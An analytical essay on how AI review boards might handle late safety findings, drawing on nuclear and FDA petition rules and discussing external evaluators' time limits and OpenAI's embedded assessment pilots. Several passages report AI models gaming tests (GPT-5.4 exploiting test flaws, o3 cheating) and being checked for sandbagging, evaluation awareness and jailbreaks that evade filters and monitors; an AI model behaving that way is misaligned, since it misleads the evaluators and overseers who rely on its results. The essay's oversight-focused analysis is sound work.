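The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a very demanding standard for reopening a record. Even Fukushima, the worst nuclear accident in 25 years, wasn't enough to reopen the record for a similar reactor. But the NRC was already working out what the accident meant for every American reactor, so it could refuse to reopen one case without ignoring Fukushima. An AI developer that rejects a late finding often has no second process to consider it.

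The obvious criticism is that the standard can require people to show what an analysis would find before anyone has done it. Massachusetts made its request within months of the accident, when engineers were still working out what had happened. The state could show that something important had changed, but showing what a new analysis would conclude was much harder. A standard like that will exclude some valid concerns, and is most likely to do so when the evidence is new.

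Even objections raised through the ordinary process can be hard to get heard. When citizens' groups opposed a new licence for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, partly because of corrosion in a safety structure, the board accepted one of their objections for a hearing and rejected several others. After the hearing, it decided that the accepted objection lacked merit. A federal appeals court turned down the groups' challenge in 2011. The objections may have been weak, so these results don't show that the board was unfair.

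The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Public Comments* support keeping the public's opportunity to raise concerns, but ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to tell its boards to screen late objections more strictly. They say boards should exclude anything that is immaterial or wouldn't significantly improve the review. That is reasonable when reviewers can tell what is immaterial without investigating it first, as they often can for a reactor but often can't for a new AI model.

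### What "material" should mean for an AI model

New evidence passes the materiality test if, assuming it is true, it would probably have changed the decision. That assumption makes the test easier to pass than the nuclear rule, which calls for sworn evidence at the outset. It also separates whether a finding is right from whether it would matter, two questions that people tend to mix up in a tense meeting. Nobody needs to spend two days checking a finding that wouldn't matter, and the board can weigh how likely the others are to be true.

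How much evidence is enough also depends on what the original decision required. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under that approach, a late finding is enough if it undermines the company's reason for ruling the danger out, even if it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

Suppose OpenAI's staff conclude that a model can't break into well-defended systems because it failed all 40 of their test attacks. Four days before release, an engineer discovers that a broken tool made 25 of those attacks impossible. That leaves only 15 failures that count as evidence. If the staff wouldn't have ruled out the danger based on those 15, the discovery should be enough to reopen the assessment. The engineer hasn't shown that the model can break into anything, but the board's own standard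 doesn't require that.

The margin by which the model passed also matters. Suppose a board accepts a filter if it lets through no more than 10 in every 1,000 dangerous requests, and in testing it let through 2. If a new trick for getting past the filter raises the figure to 6, the weakness is worth fixing but wouldn't have changed the decision. An increase to 40 would have. If the filter had let through 9 in testing, a trick that added 2 more would be enough to change it. A board that passed a model narrowly should therefore be easier to persuade to reopen the assessment, and it should record the margin.

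Small findings can add up. Suppose a filter lets through 2 requests per 1,000 and the limit is 10. If three testers each find a separate trick that lets through 3 more, no single trick pushes the filter past the limit, but together they raise the rate to 11. The nuclear rule requires a specific explanation for each issue, which is good discipline but also makes it easy to dismiss issues one at a time. An AI review board should keep a list of the findings it has rejected as too small and check their combined effect whenever a new one arrives.

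A "different decision" should include approval with stricter conditions as well as a refusal to release. The evidence is material if it would have led the board to approve the model for 200 vetted companies instead of the general public, or to require a stronger filter. If only a refusal counted, the board would have to ignore problems that it could easily fix.

### Four common late findings

A jailbreak found after an assessment is complete is nearly always new evidence, but it isn't always important enough to reopen the assessment. One that makes the model write insulting poems doesn't justify reopening an assessment of biological risk. Even a more serious jailbreak may not change the decision if the board assumed that skilled users would sometimes get past the filter and relied on monitors to catch them.

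A jailbreak that gets past the filter is much more worrying if it also avoids the monitors, works nearly every time, or is simple enough for a beginner to copy. A tester can measure these in a day or two, so a late request about a jailbreak should include the results where possible. If engineers then fix the filter, the board may need to review only the filter again.

Suppose engineers retrain the release candidate after sign-off to fix an annoying behavior. Nobody can show that the new version would have failed the assessment, because nobody has tested it. If the board applied the nuclear standard literally, it would therefore have to reject a request to reopen the assessment.

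Whoever wants to keep using the old assessment for a new version of the model should have to show that the new version is similar enough to the old one, for example by rerunning the automated tests and comparing the scores. If only the hacking scores have changed, the board can reopen the assessment of hacking and leave the rest alone. The NRC similarly allows a record to stay open on the issues still in dispute and close on everything else. Minor changes, such as fixing a spelling mistake on the model's welcome page, shouldn't reopen any part of the assessment.

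Someone who finds a fault in a test may have no evidence that the model is dangerous. The fault can still matter as much as a bad score, because OpenAI counts the soundness of a test's method as part of the evidence when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

How much a flaw in a test matters depends on what other evidence the board had. Losing one test may change nothing if an expert panel and two other tests independently reached the same conclusion, but if the whole sign-off relied on that test, the board has lost its reason for approving the release. The direction of the error also matters, because a fault that made the model look *more* dangerous than it is might justify loosening a safeguard later, but not holding up the release. Often the quickest answer is to fix the test and run it again.

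**A repeated objection** isn't new evidence, even if it's made more forcefully or more people sign it. If the board has already considered the objection and written down why it disagreed, it can point to that answer. This is the easiest of the four cases, but boards can still get it wrong.

One mistake is to treat an objection as answered because people have heard it many times. A tester may have complained about a weak filter in every meeting since March without anyone telling the board. If the sign-off record doesn't mention the complaint, the board probably never considered it.

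The other mistake is to dismiss new evidence because it concerns a worry the board has already considered. Suppose the tester said in March that the filter might not work in Welsh, and the board decided that such a failure was unlikely. If the tester shows in May that the filter fails on 300 of 400 dangerous requests in Welsh, that result is new evidence.

### Where the comparison with nuclear power fails

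The biggest difference is that the evidence about AI is so new. An engineer who thinks a pipe will crack can draw on decades of research into how metals wear out. Ziosi and colleagues describe a notable lack of stable scientific consensus on managing frontier AI risks and attribute it to the rapid pace of technical change. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, along with most of its danger levels for losing control of a model.

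When experts disagree about what a test measures, an expert can't honestly swear that a different result was likely. A strict standard that requires this would therefore exclude warnings about the newest dangers more often than warnings about familiar ones. When the possible harm is severe, it would be better to accept a preliminary result if the tester describes it clearly and proposes a way to check it.

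People who challenge a reactor licence also see far more than an external evaluator of an AI model, who may have little more than access to the model and the previous version's safety report. The NRC's staff ordinarily put the application, their letters to the applicant and related documents in a public database. People can ask for access to some sensitive information even before they file an objection, and once a board agrees to hear the objection, the applicant has to hand over relevant documents.

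A fair rule would require the evaluator to show what they found and how to reproduce it, and the developer, which has the sign-off record, to explain in writing why the finding wouldn't have changed the decision. It would be unfair to ask an evaluator without that record to prove that the board would have decided differently.

American law also limits whom the NRC can hold to its stricter standard. In *Deukmejian v. NRC* (1984), the NRC had required a challenger to meet the reopening standard to contest an extension of a reactor's low-power licence. A federal appeals court ruled that the extension was a separate matter and that the NRC had wrongly restricted the challenger's right to a hearing. The NRC now accepts that people must have at least one chance to take part before it closes the record.

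The same principle would help many external evaluators of AI. If a developer gives an evaluator the model only after sign-off, the board should treat the evaluator's first report like any other test result, even though it arrives late, because it doesn't repeat an argument the board has already rejected.

The nuclear rules are also a poor guide to what should happen while someone examines a late finding. Under the NRC's proposal, a late challenge stops a licence from taking effect only if the challenger shows either that irreparable harm is "imminent, certain, and great" or that they are virtually certain to win.

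That is easier to defend when the regulator can order a reactor to shut down later. A developer cannot shut down a model after publishing its weights. AI findings are also often much quicker to check. The NRC's proposed timetable allows 52 days just to decide whether most late objections deserve a hearing, while a tester can sometimes demonstrate a jailbreak in ten minutes. When the board can check a finding that quickly, it should require much less evidence before agreeing to do so.

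Finally, an AI company has a product to launch, unlike an NRC licensing board. The people at the company who judge whether new evidence would have changed the decision may be the same people who made it, and if they conclude that it would have, they are admitting that they approved the release on an unsound basis. At least one person who didn't take part in the original sign-off should help decide whether to reopen it.

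## How can a board refuse requests made only to delay?

The materiality test helps a board decide which late findings justify reopening an assessment, but someone has to examine each finding first. That takes time, so a person who only wants a delay can get one by making a request. A board needs a quick way to refuse requests made only to delay, without also refusing a tester who has found a real problem but explained it badly.

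### Who would want to stall a release?

Teams inside a company compete for computing power and launch dates. If a coding model and a video model need the same servers in June, the video team gains when a safety question delays the coding model. A competitor could try to delay the launch by sending a regulator an alarming report with little evidence a week beforehand. An employee who argued in March that the company should never build the model, and lost, may repeat the argument in May as a request for more tests. That employee probably believes the argument, which makes it harder to recognise that the request is meant to delay.

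These examples are hypothetical. In the best-known AI cases, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the people who wanted more time seem to have been sincere. OpenAI evidently thinks stalling is possible, since its no-filibuster clause is meant to prevent it. But the American drug industry provides far better evidence, because companies there have had a strong financial reason to stall and Congress passed a law to stop them.

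### How drug companies stalled their rivals

When a drug's patent ends, other companies can sell cheaper generic copies once the FDA, the US drug regulator, approves them. Anyone who thinks a copy is unsafe can send the FDA a *citizen petition*, a formal request to take or not take some action. The company that sells the original can also file one, and each day that approval is delayed extends its monopoly.

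The law professor Michael Carrier gives several examples of late petitions in *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (2018). Bayer filed one the day before the patent on Mirena, its contraceptive device, expired. Mylan, which marketed the EpiPen for severe allergic reactions, filed one against a rival version in January 2015. The rival's maker had handed over detailed drawings and instructions for its device in a lawsuit in September 2010, and Carrier thinks Mylan very likely knew about them.

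Congress tried to stop this in 2007 with section 505(q) of the main US drug law. It applies to petitions that could delay generics and some other drugs with a shortened approval process, and it has four main rules:

- The FDA may not delay an approval because of a petition unless it decides that the delay is necessary to protect public health.
- The FDA must give a final answer within 150 days (180 until 2012). It can't extend this deadline, even if the petitioner agrees.
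- The petitioner must sign a statement, under penalty of perjury, giving the date they learned of the information and naming anyone who paid them to file. They must also confirm that the petition includes any unfavourable data they know of.
- The FDA may deny a petition at any point if its primary purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue "on its face". This is called *summary denial*.

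*Citizen Petitions and Petitions for Stay of Action Subject to Section 505(q)* (2019) explains how the FDA applies the first rule. The agency first asks whether the drug would be ready for approval without the petition. If not, the petition isn't delaying anything. If the drug would be ready, the FDA asks whether approving it now could harm public health if the petitioner turned out to be right. If so, the FDA waits until it has resolved the issue.

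An AI review board could use the same thought experiment to decide whether to impose a provisional hold before it knows whether a tester's report is correct. Suppose a tester reports that a filter against biological weapons fails in Portuguese. If the tester is right, releasing the model could cause enormous harm, so the board should hold the release while someone checks. If the tester instead reports that the model gives the wrong museum opening hours, the board can release it and check later.

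These holds can be very short. The FDA's *Seventh Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* lists only one approval delayed by a petition in the year to September 2014, and it was five days late. By the FDA's count, nine petitions delayed ten approvals from 2008 to 2015. Carrier thinks this count is too low. Answering a petition can slow the review of the drug itself, but the FDA doesn't count a delay if the drug still isn't ready when the 150 days end.

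Petitions also took up FDA staff time. The law made the agency put these petitions ahead of other work, including other petitions about the safety of drugs that patients were already taking. An AI board could make the same mistake if it promised a fast answer to every late request and had to take staff off more important tests to provide it.

### One petition in 265

By September 2023 the FDA had resolved 265 of these petitions. It denied 189 in full (71%) and granted 10 in full and 58 in part, according to its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*. Petitioners withdrew the other eight.

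Carrier reports a higher rate from his study with Carl Minniti, which found that the FDA denied 92% of the petitions filed between 2011 and 2015. The figure was 98% for petitions filed within six months of the end of a patent or other exclusive right. Carrier and Minniti may have counted partial denials as denials. In the FDA's own figures for the same years, full and partial denials together come to 93%.

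The FDA normally denies a petition without comment if answering it would mean judging part of an application before finishing its review of the whole. Because some denials give no opinion on the petition's substance, they don't show that about nine petitions in ten were stalling tactics.

The FDA also denies most petitions from people with no drug to protect. *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety* found that the agency denied 87.3% of petitions from individuals, non-profit organisations and other government bodies between 2001 and 2013. A common reason was that the petitioner offered no new information. These petitions covered a wider range of subjects, so the two denial rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a high rate is weak evidence of petitioners' motives.

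The FDA rarely accused anyone of stalling. By 2014 it had never summarily denied a petition for this reason, although it believed some companies were filing petitions mainly to delay competitors. It called the legal test "extremely difficult to meet" because a petition must both be intended mainly to delay and lack substance. The FDA seems to have made its first accusation in December 2021, and it had made no others by September 2023.

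That case involved Vasostrict, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure. Pink Sheet's *FDA Slams Citizen Petition* reports that its maker, Par, asked the FDA in November 2021 not to approve a copy by Eagle Pharmaceuticals unless Eagle showed that the copy's pH would stay within set limits throughout its shelf life. Par argued that the pH was likely to drift upwards.

The FDA replied 37 days later that Par had given no evidence of a drift, and that a court had already rejected the argument in a patent case between the two companies. Par's petition had relied on findings the parties proposed to the court and hadn't addressed the findings the court made. The FDA approved Eagle's drug the same day. The FDA's *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* confirms that the agency also referred the petition to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition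 law.

Par's lawyer, Chad Landmon, denied that the company wanted a delay. He said the court had never seen data on batches at the upper end of Eagle's permitted range. He had also raised the issue in a private letter to the FDA on September 10, after the relevant information became public at a trial in July. By Par's account, the FDA replied on October 27 that a letter was the wrong way to raise the issue. If so, waiting for that reply accounts for nearly seven weeks of Par's apparent lateness.

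The FDA's case against Par was mostly about evidence. The agency could have denied the petition for lack of evidence, without mentioning Par's purpose, and approved Eagle's drug on the same day.

Punishing someone for stalling is also slow. In 2017 the FTC sued Shire ViroPharma over 24 petitions and 22 other filings about a single antibiotic. A court dismissed the case because the company had stopped almost five years before the suit and the FTC hadn't shown that the company was about to break the law again.

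Petitions under section 505(q) fell from 28 in fiscal year 2014 to four in fiscal year 2023. The FDA thinks its 2019 guidance, which lists signs that a petition was filed to cause delay, may have helped. But the guidance also narrowed the definition of a 505(q) petition, so part of the fall may only reflect a change in what the FDA counts.

### Why evidence is a safer test than motive

A finding can be correct even if the person reporting it has a bad motive. The video team that wants the servers may have discovered that the coding model can break into hospital networks. A competitor may know better than most people where such models fail. A board that ignores a finding because of who sent it could release a dangerous model.

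Section 505(q) handles this well because it allows summary denial only when a request has a bad purpose and raises no valid issue. A greedy company with a real safety concern still gets an answer.

People who have worked towards a launch for months are also more likely to mistake a sincere request for stalling than the reverse, because they will find it easy to believe that anyone in the way is just being difficult. If they wrongly accuse a tester of stalling, they may lose that tester's finding and discourage the next person from coming forward, whereas treating a staller as sincere usually loses only the time it takes to check a claim.

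Carrier adds the practical objection that you can't tell from a petition why someone filed it, because insincere petitions raise safety concerns in the same language as sincere ones. He would drop both conditions for summary denial and require people to file within a year of learning about a problem, with a waiver for unusual cases. For example, a study might show that a drug harms one group of patients, and another might show two years later that it harms a similar group. Someone who petitions after the second study could arguably have done so after the first, but rejecting the petition for that reason would be harsh.

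A year is far too long for an AI release, but the same principle applies. A board can check a date against emails and test logs, but it has much less evidence of a person's intentions.

Some of the FDA's warning signs would work well for AI, such as filing a petition with little or no data, repeating an issue the agency has already answered, or waiting an unreasonably long time to file. Others would need more care. The FDA counts it against petitioners if they file close to the first date on which it could approve the drug. That makes sense for drug companies, which know years ahead when a patent will expire, but an AI tester may receive the release candidate only eight days before launch. The FDA also considers a petitioner's history of stalling. An AI board should be wary of copying this, because a tester who asked for more time before each of the last three releases may just be very careful.

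Motive can still affect how a board checks a claim. If the person making the request would gain from a delay, the board can ask someone without a stake to reproduce the result, which is more useful than arguing about whether the person is sincere. If someone faked a result, the company can discipline them after the board has decided about the release.

Courts have long dealt with last-minute requests for an adjournment, which American courts call a "continuance". Under the US federal rules for civil cases, a party who wants to change the court's schedule has to show good cause, which depends largely on whether the party was diligent. In *Ungar v. Sarafite* (1964), the Supreme Court held that no mechanical test can settle when refusing an adjournment is unfair, because the answer depends on the circumstances, especially the reasons the judge heard at the time. Judges sometimes ask whether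 a request is a ploy. An AI company's board is much less neutral than a judge because it has a product to launch, so it should rely more on dates and evidence than on its own view of the requester's motives.

### Rules that a junior tester could live with

A board can borrow most of section 505(q) without judging anyone's motive. It would ask for new evidence and the date the person learned of it, and allow one request per issue. In return, it would answer within a fixed time and give its reasons in writing. Depending on the details, any of these rules could silence a junior employee or someone who learned of a problem late.

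Asking for new evidence is the most useful of these rules. The attorneys general of Connecticut and Illinois sent the FDA four petitions without data, and the FDA denied them all. Each attorney general later succeeded in part with a petition that included data, which came from an academic group in one case and the consumer organisation Public Citizen in the other. A junior tester who has seen a model do something alarming twice may not have help like that, or the computing time to repeat the test 500 times.

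The board should require only a clear record of what the tester saw and a proposed check that could settle the question, and it should provide the computing time for that check itself. The experts who felt that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was slightly off could probably have met this standard by handing over a few of the conversations that bothered them, but they could not have met one that required statistics.

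Giving a date is easy for most people. The FDA estimates that preparing its signed statement takes about 30 minutes, and a petitioner who learned different facts at different times can list several dates. A tester might write, "I saw the first failure on June 3 and realised on June 9 that the filter was causing it." The dates protect people who learned late by showing that they acted promptly.

The rule is harder on someone who kept quiet for two weeks because they were afraid of their manager. If admitting the delay would get the request rejected, they may lie about the date or never speak up. The board should instead ask them to explain the delay, and "my manager told me to drop it" is a good explanation. Lateness alone should never be enough to reject evidence of severe harm. The nuclear rules make a similar exception for grave issues.

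The board should also be lenient about the form of requests. The FDA refuses to review a petition if its signed statement differs by even one word from the text in the law. A petitioner who writes "me" instead of "the party on whose behalf this petition is submitted" has to withdraw the petition and file a new one. Drug companies have lawyers to get the wording right. A tester filling in a form late at night is more likely to make a mistake than someone practised at delaying releases.

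The board could broaden the FDA's question about payments by asking whether the person making the request works for a competitor or belongs to a team that would gain if the release slipped. The board shouldn't count the answer against the finding, but could use it to decide when to have a second person reproduce the result.

A limit of one request per issue would stop the kind of campaign that the FTC accused ViroPharma of running. The FDA complained in its fiscal 2014 report that the same petitioners often came back about the same drug, and that it sometimes had to write several separate replies. To make the limit work, the board should ask requesters for everything they know about the issue, so that they can't hold some of it back for a later request.

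A limit on repeat requests could hurt a junior tester whose first tests are clumsy. Suppose the tester reports that the model gave dangerous help in 3 of 20 attempts, and the board decides this is too few to matter. A colleague then suggests better prompts, and the model gives dangerous help in 12 of 20. The tester should be able to make a new request because the evidence is new. The limit also shouldn't stop a colleague from raising the same issue with their own evidence, or someone could block a serious objection by making a weak version of it first.

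A deadline for the board's answer protects both sides. The developer knows when the uncertainty will end, and the tester knows the request won't sit unread until launch day. The FDA met its deadline for nearly all the petitions it received between 2008 and 2014. However, a deadline can lead to empty answers, such as the FDA's denials without comment. If the FDA misses its deadline, the law treats this as a final decision, which the petitioner can challenge in court. An AI tester usually can't go to court, so a board's silence should never count as a refusal.

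Written reasons are especially valuable to junior staff, because a senior colleague can no longer dismiss their requests with a remark in a corridor. The board should give its reasons early enough before the launch for the requester to respond. The FDA sometimes denies a petition and approves the drug on the same day, as it did with Par, which leaves the petitioner no time to challenge the denial before the approval. Judges have criticised the agency for this. If a board gives its reasons an hour before a release, the tester who made the request has almost no chance to point out that the board misread the data.

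The board's written reasons for refusing a request should discuss the finding without naming the person who reported it. Otherwise, a junior tester may keep quiet about a real problem to avoid being permanently on record as someone who annoyed the launch team.

### When the developer causes the lateness

A developer can also abuse the rules against late requests. Suppose it sets June 10 as the last day for ordinary objections and plans to launch on June 20. It gives an external evaluator the release candidate on June 9, then dismisses everything the evaluator reports after June 10 as too late. The developer can claim that the evaluator missed its chance to object, even though the evaluator had only about a day to test the model.

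Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before its release, so evaluators may get it late even if the developer didn't plan that. Late access causes evaluators the same problem either way, so a rule that protected them only when they could prove the developer had planned it would help almost none of them.

The board should count each reviewer's deadline from the day that reviewer receives the release candidate. If reviewers have 14 days to raise ordinary objections, one who gets the model on June 1 has until June 15, and one who gets it on June 9 has until June 23. The developer can still launch on June 20, but it must treat an objection from the second reviewer on June 22 as on time. To get all ordinary objections before the launch, it must give every reviewer the model by June 6.

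This makes the developer bear the consequences of late access, which is fair because the developer controls when reviewers get the model. It also follows from the FDA's approach to lateness, which asks when petitioners knew about a problem or reasonably should have known. Nobody can reasonably be expected to know how a release candidate behaves before they have access to it.

If the developer provides only partial access at first, the 14-day objection period should start separately for each part of the system, when the evaluator gets access to that part. For example, an evaluator might get the model on June 1 but have to wait until June 8 for the filter that will protect it or the tool that lets it run code. The 14 days for objections about the late part should then start on June 8. The period should also pause while the evaluator's access is broken or the developer leaves an essential question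 unanswered.

The same goes for documents. If the developer shares a summary of the sign-off only the day before launch, objections to the reasoning in that summary can't yet count as late.

Restarting the whole clock after every change to the release candidate might discourage a developer from fixing a safety problem in the last week, but never restarting it would let the developer release a different version from the one evaluators tested. A reasonable compromise is to restart the clock only for the risks that a change could affect. The developer should have to explain which risks those are, and if it can't, the whole clock should restart.

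This arrangement mostly doesn't help slow reviewers, because the clock starts when the model arrives, even if the evaluator doesn't open it for ten days. The clock can start earlier for internal testers who worked with an earlier snapshot. If a flaw was easy to see in a snapshot they tested in April, they can't call it new in June just because the release candidate also has it. They may still have a good explanation for not reporting it sooner, for example that their job in April was to test something else.

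All this depends on a reliable record of who received what and when. For each delivery, the developer and the reviewer should both confirm the exact version, the date and anything missing. The review board should keep this record, because the launch team would benefit from recording an earlier start date. After several releases, the record would show whether reviewers received the model late once or nearly every time.

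## What can outside evaluators do when they have too little time?

The developer usually decides how long an external evaluator has to test a release candidate. An evaluator who receives it nine days before launch has a good excuse for objecting late, but has only nine days to look for problems. If the time is too short, the evaluator can ask for more, publish a weaker result or publish nothing.

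### What evaluators can find in days, weeks and a month

The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run public benchmarks, reuse prompts from earlier work and do some basic red-teaming, according to Charnock and colleagues. If they find nothing, the developer learns mainly that the model lacks the weaknesses that existing tests can detect.

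With two or three weeks, evaluators can try more attacks and read more of the model's answers, but they usually still can't build custom scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. Without good scaffolding, a model may fail at something a determined user could get it to do.

The 20 business days in the EU's code of practice are long enough to design tests for a specific model, fix the ones that break and repeat them until the statistics are reliable. Charnock and colleagues assume that the evaluator's staff stays the same size, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. A developer could allow all 20 days and still get a shallow evaluation if the evaluator can spare only one person.

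Repetition matters most for rare failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who makes 300 attempts has a 26% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). With 3,000 attempts, the chance is 95%. A report of no failures therefore means little unless it also gives the number of attempts.

A computer can make 3,000 attempts overnight, but people still need time to check the results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR's test of GPT-5.4. METR estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can reliably complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Its initial estimate was about 13 hours, but this fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 had exploited flaws in some of the tests instead of doing the work. Without time for that review, METR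 would have published a figure about twice as high.

Rushed testing can also underestimate a model's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute tested models in simulated hacking exercises and raised the limit on how much text the models could process from 10 million tokens (short pieces of text) to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. An evaluator who has time only for the smaller test should report the score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

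A developer that can't give evaluators more days can partly compensate by giving them better access. Many evaluators get only *black-box access*, so they can question the model but can't examine its internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks. With somewhat deeper access, an evaluator can read the probability the model gives to each possible next word, which is more precise than estimating it from a large sample of answers. The developer can also share its own test results so that the evaluator doesn't spend three of nine days repeating the tests. Deeper access helps less if the evaluator has to spend the days saved learning to use it.

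If a model changes during a longer testing window, an evaluator can do the slow work on an early checkpoint and then repeat the most important tests on the release candidate. If the scores match, the earlier work probably still holds, and if they don't, the evaluator has a strong reason to ask for more time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, that external evaluators of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

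*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting each finding to the version and conditions the evaluator tested. A developer that retrained the model after the evaluation could not then present the old result as a finding about the new version.

### What to do when the time runs out

Evaluators can start by **asking for more time**, ideally for a specific check, such as three days to find out whether the model cheated in any of 200 successful attempts. But the developer can refuse, and even a long extension may not be enough.

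After the Hugging Face breach, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they had to give a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

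**Reporting with stated limits** is the most common choice. METR did this in April 2025 after three weeks with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It warned that it had tested the models quickly, with only simple scaffolding, and that they could probably do better with more effort. Readers could therefore treat the scores as a minimum. Even in that short time, METR caught o3 cheating on some of the tasks.

Some evaluators now publish more detail about what could be wrong with their results. In 2026 Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test if a high score might stop its release. The model answered correctly. But Apollo read the model's reasoning and found that 52% of the samples contained clear signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. The correct answers are still reassuring, but less so than if the model had not suspected this.

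OpenAI wants evaluators' reports to include the claim and exact system they tested, the budget, the methods and the checks for errors. The list is good but omits how many days the evaluator had with the model and what access the developer refused. Without these facts, a reader can't tell whether an evaluator skipped a test because it was unnecessary or because there was no time.

**Declining to give a conclusion** is right when the evaluator's evidence is consistent with both a safe model and a dangerous one. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as dangerous because it can't rule the danger out, so "we couldn't tell" might change its decision. However, the developer may mention in its system card that a respected outside group tested the model and leave out that the group reached no conclusion. Evaluators should get the developer to agree beforehand to either print their statement in full or not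 mention them.

**Publishing a disagreement** puts more pressure on the developer. METR did this in its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public report understated how much the company's research had sped up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

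A disagreement that precise shows readers where to look. But METR published it on November 5, more than two months after Anthropic's August report. An evaluator with four days before a launch would have to send the developer a rougher version privately and publish the full argument later.

**Continuing after release** lets evaluators finish the tests they had to drop. This is reasonable for a hosted model but much less useful for an open-weight one. Evaluators also need to keep their special access, because the public version has query limits and safeguards that can hide what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping the tested version available after a newer one replaces it, so others can repeat the work.

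Apollo Research thinks none of this goes far enough. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, even with more time, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposes putting evaluators inside the company.

### The assessors inside OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI, after Anthropic made a similar promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four groups on November 16.

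| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't freely publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR had proposed a broader survey |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are any good | It can't publish results on internal-only models |
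| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Assessors who work inside an AI company get much better access than they would in a week with a finished model. Depending on their task, they may also see source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

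Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, records of past tests and OpenAI's safety case documents. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI's list for ordinary reports does not include this information.

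OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms are similar, but OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove something just because it is unfavourable. Both groups can tell readers if the redactions affected their conclusions.

Apollo's rule for conversations is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions, according to terms that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. Readers would then know that information was missing, but probably not that it concerned a monitor.

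This rule is fair in one respect, since an employee can be mistaken and a rumour in an official-looking report could do real damage. But it gives OpenAI a say over the findings that are hardest to prove from documents, and people's worries in the last week before a launch are often hard to document.

### Do the terms match the promise?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four outside groups seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none had access to Slack, where staff message each other. Employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A junior tester who is afraid of a manager therefore can't raise a late concern confidentially through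 Apollo.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. Zvi reports that the stated reason for the firings involved sharing information with outside safety collaborators. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an assessor. Zvi welcomed the four projects but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

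OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce, which agreed to the terms and has no obvious reason to criticize them, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's reply is a decent argument for starting small, but that isn't what Altman promised.

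The pilots also fall short of what researchers had recommended. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. A six-week visit might not overlap with the last weeks before any major release.

### Can an assessor delay a release?

None of the four seems to have that power. Transluce's agreement comes closest. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

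Suppose Transluce discovers on a Monday that OpenAI's main deception test misses most deceptive answers, and a model that passed the test is due for release on Friday. Transluce can tell its contact at OpenAI immediately. It can probably also reach the committee by Friday, although its terms describe that route as being for disputes about working conditions and don't mention urgent safety findings. It can't warn the public, because the model is still internal-only. That restriction presumably ends at release, too late to affect the go/no-go decision.

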